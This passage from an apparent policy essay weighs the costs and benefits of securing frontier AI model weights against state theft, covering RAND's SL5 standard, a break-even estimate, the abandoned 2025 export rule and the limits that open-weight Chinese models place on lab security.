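The advantage could last longer if an intruder stayed inside a lab's network and took each new model as it appeared, or if a stolen model were good enough at AI research to help build its successor. Harjas worries most about the second possibility and argues that a stolen "superhuman automated researcher" would erase the US lead just when labs needed that lead in order to slow down and work on safety. Harjas concludes that US labs should not advance the frontier until they can keep out state hackers.

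The danger is real, but the US might not lose its whole advantage. Both sides would have the same automated researcher, but the side with six times as many chips could run six times as many copies. That would matter less if research depended on a few brilliant ideas rather than many experiments. Stopping work at the frontier would also have a drawback, because Chinese labs would keep catching up without stealing anything. Harjas's conclusion is strongest if a theft is very likely and its effects would be permanent.

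### What SL5 would cost

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible for a model connected to the internet, and thought the necessary measures might take about five years to develop. Labs would need new kinds of data centers, and probably help from US security agencies. RAND suggests keeping the weights in devices that let out only the model's answers, much as banks use sealed hardware to protect encryption keys. The SL5 Task Force is building prototypes and trying to turn SL5 into a standard that companies can adopt, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, by multipliercg.

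The largest drawback of better security may be slower research. Rosen says that labs would have to isolate their systems, check their suppliers more closely and restrict what employees can access. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could slow development.

A rough calculation shows when the trade would be worthwhile. Suppose US labs are six months ahead and stricter security slows their research by 10 percent. They would lose 1.2 months of progress a year. If a theft wiped out the whole six-month lead, the security would pay for itself by reducing the yearly chance of a theft by

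1.2 / 6 = 20 percentage points

The reduction would have to be larger if the lead recovered quickly after a theft. A much smaller reduction could be enough if the thief might use the model for attacks, or if an intruder could steal one model after another.

A single lab has less incentive to protect its weights than the country as a whole. If it alone slows down to do so, it loses customers to its US competitors, who benefit from the protected national lead without slowing down themselves. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, says that labs could do much more and "should frankly be required to". Applying the same requirement to every lab would remove the disadvantage of acting first. Rosen also wants the government to give labs classified threat assessments and expert help.

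### The abandoned control on exporting weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required developers to get a license to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times the amount DeepSeek reported for V3. In May 2025, two days before companies had to begin complying, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

The decision probably made little direct difference to theft, because thieves wouldn't have applied for a license. US developers also had no plans to sell their closed models' weights to Chinese competitors. The control would have mattered more for legitimate transfers, such as when a developer wanted to serve customers from a data center abroad, because BIS could have made good security a condition of the license. Without the control, security is mainly up to developers and the cloud companies they use.

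BIS had also planned to exempt any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, since guarding it would have achieved little.

### Open-weight models

Lab security is limited for the same reason. RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model has no benefit once its developer has published it. Even if every US lab reached SL5, people could still use their copies of K3.1 Pro, and Moonshot could still publish its successor.

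Lab security protects only the lead that the best closed models have over the best open ones. Across a wide range of tasks, that lead was probably four to six months in late 2026. A thief therefore gains less as open-weight models improve, except from stealing unreleased models or abilities where open models are further behind.

Chinese open-weight models also create a problem unrelated to theft. The House Homeland Security Committee found that US companies already use them widely because they are cheap, easy to adapt and close to the frontier, and that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes how Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 set off a debate in Washington over how to respond. Better security at OpenAI and Anthropic would not settle that debate, because the Chinese models are already free to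 download.
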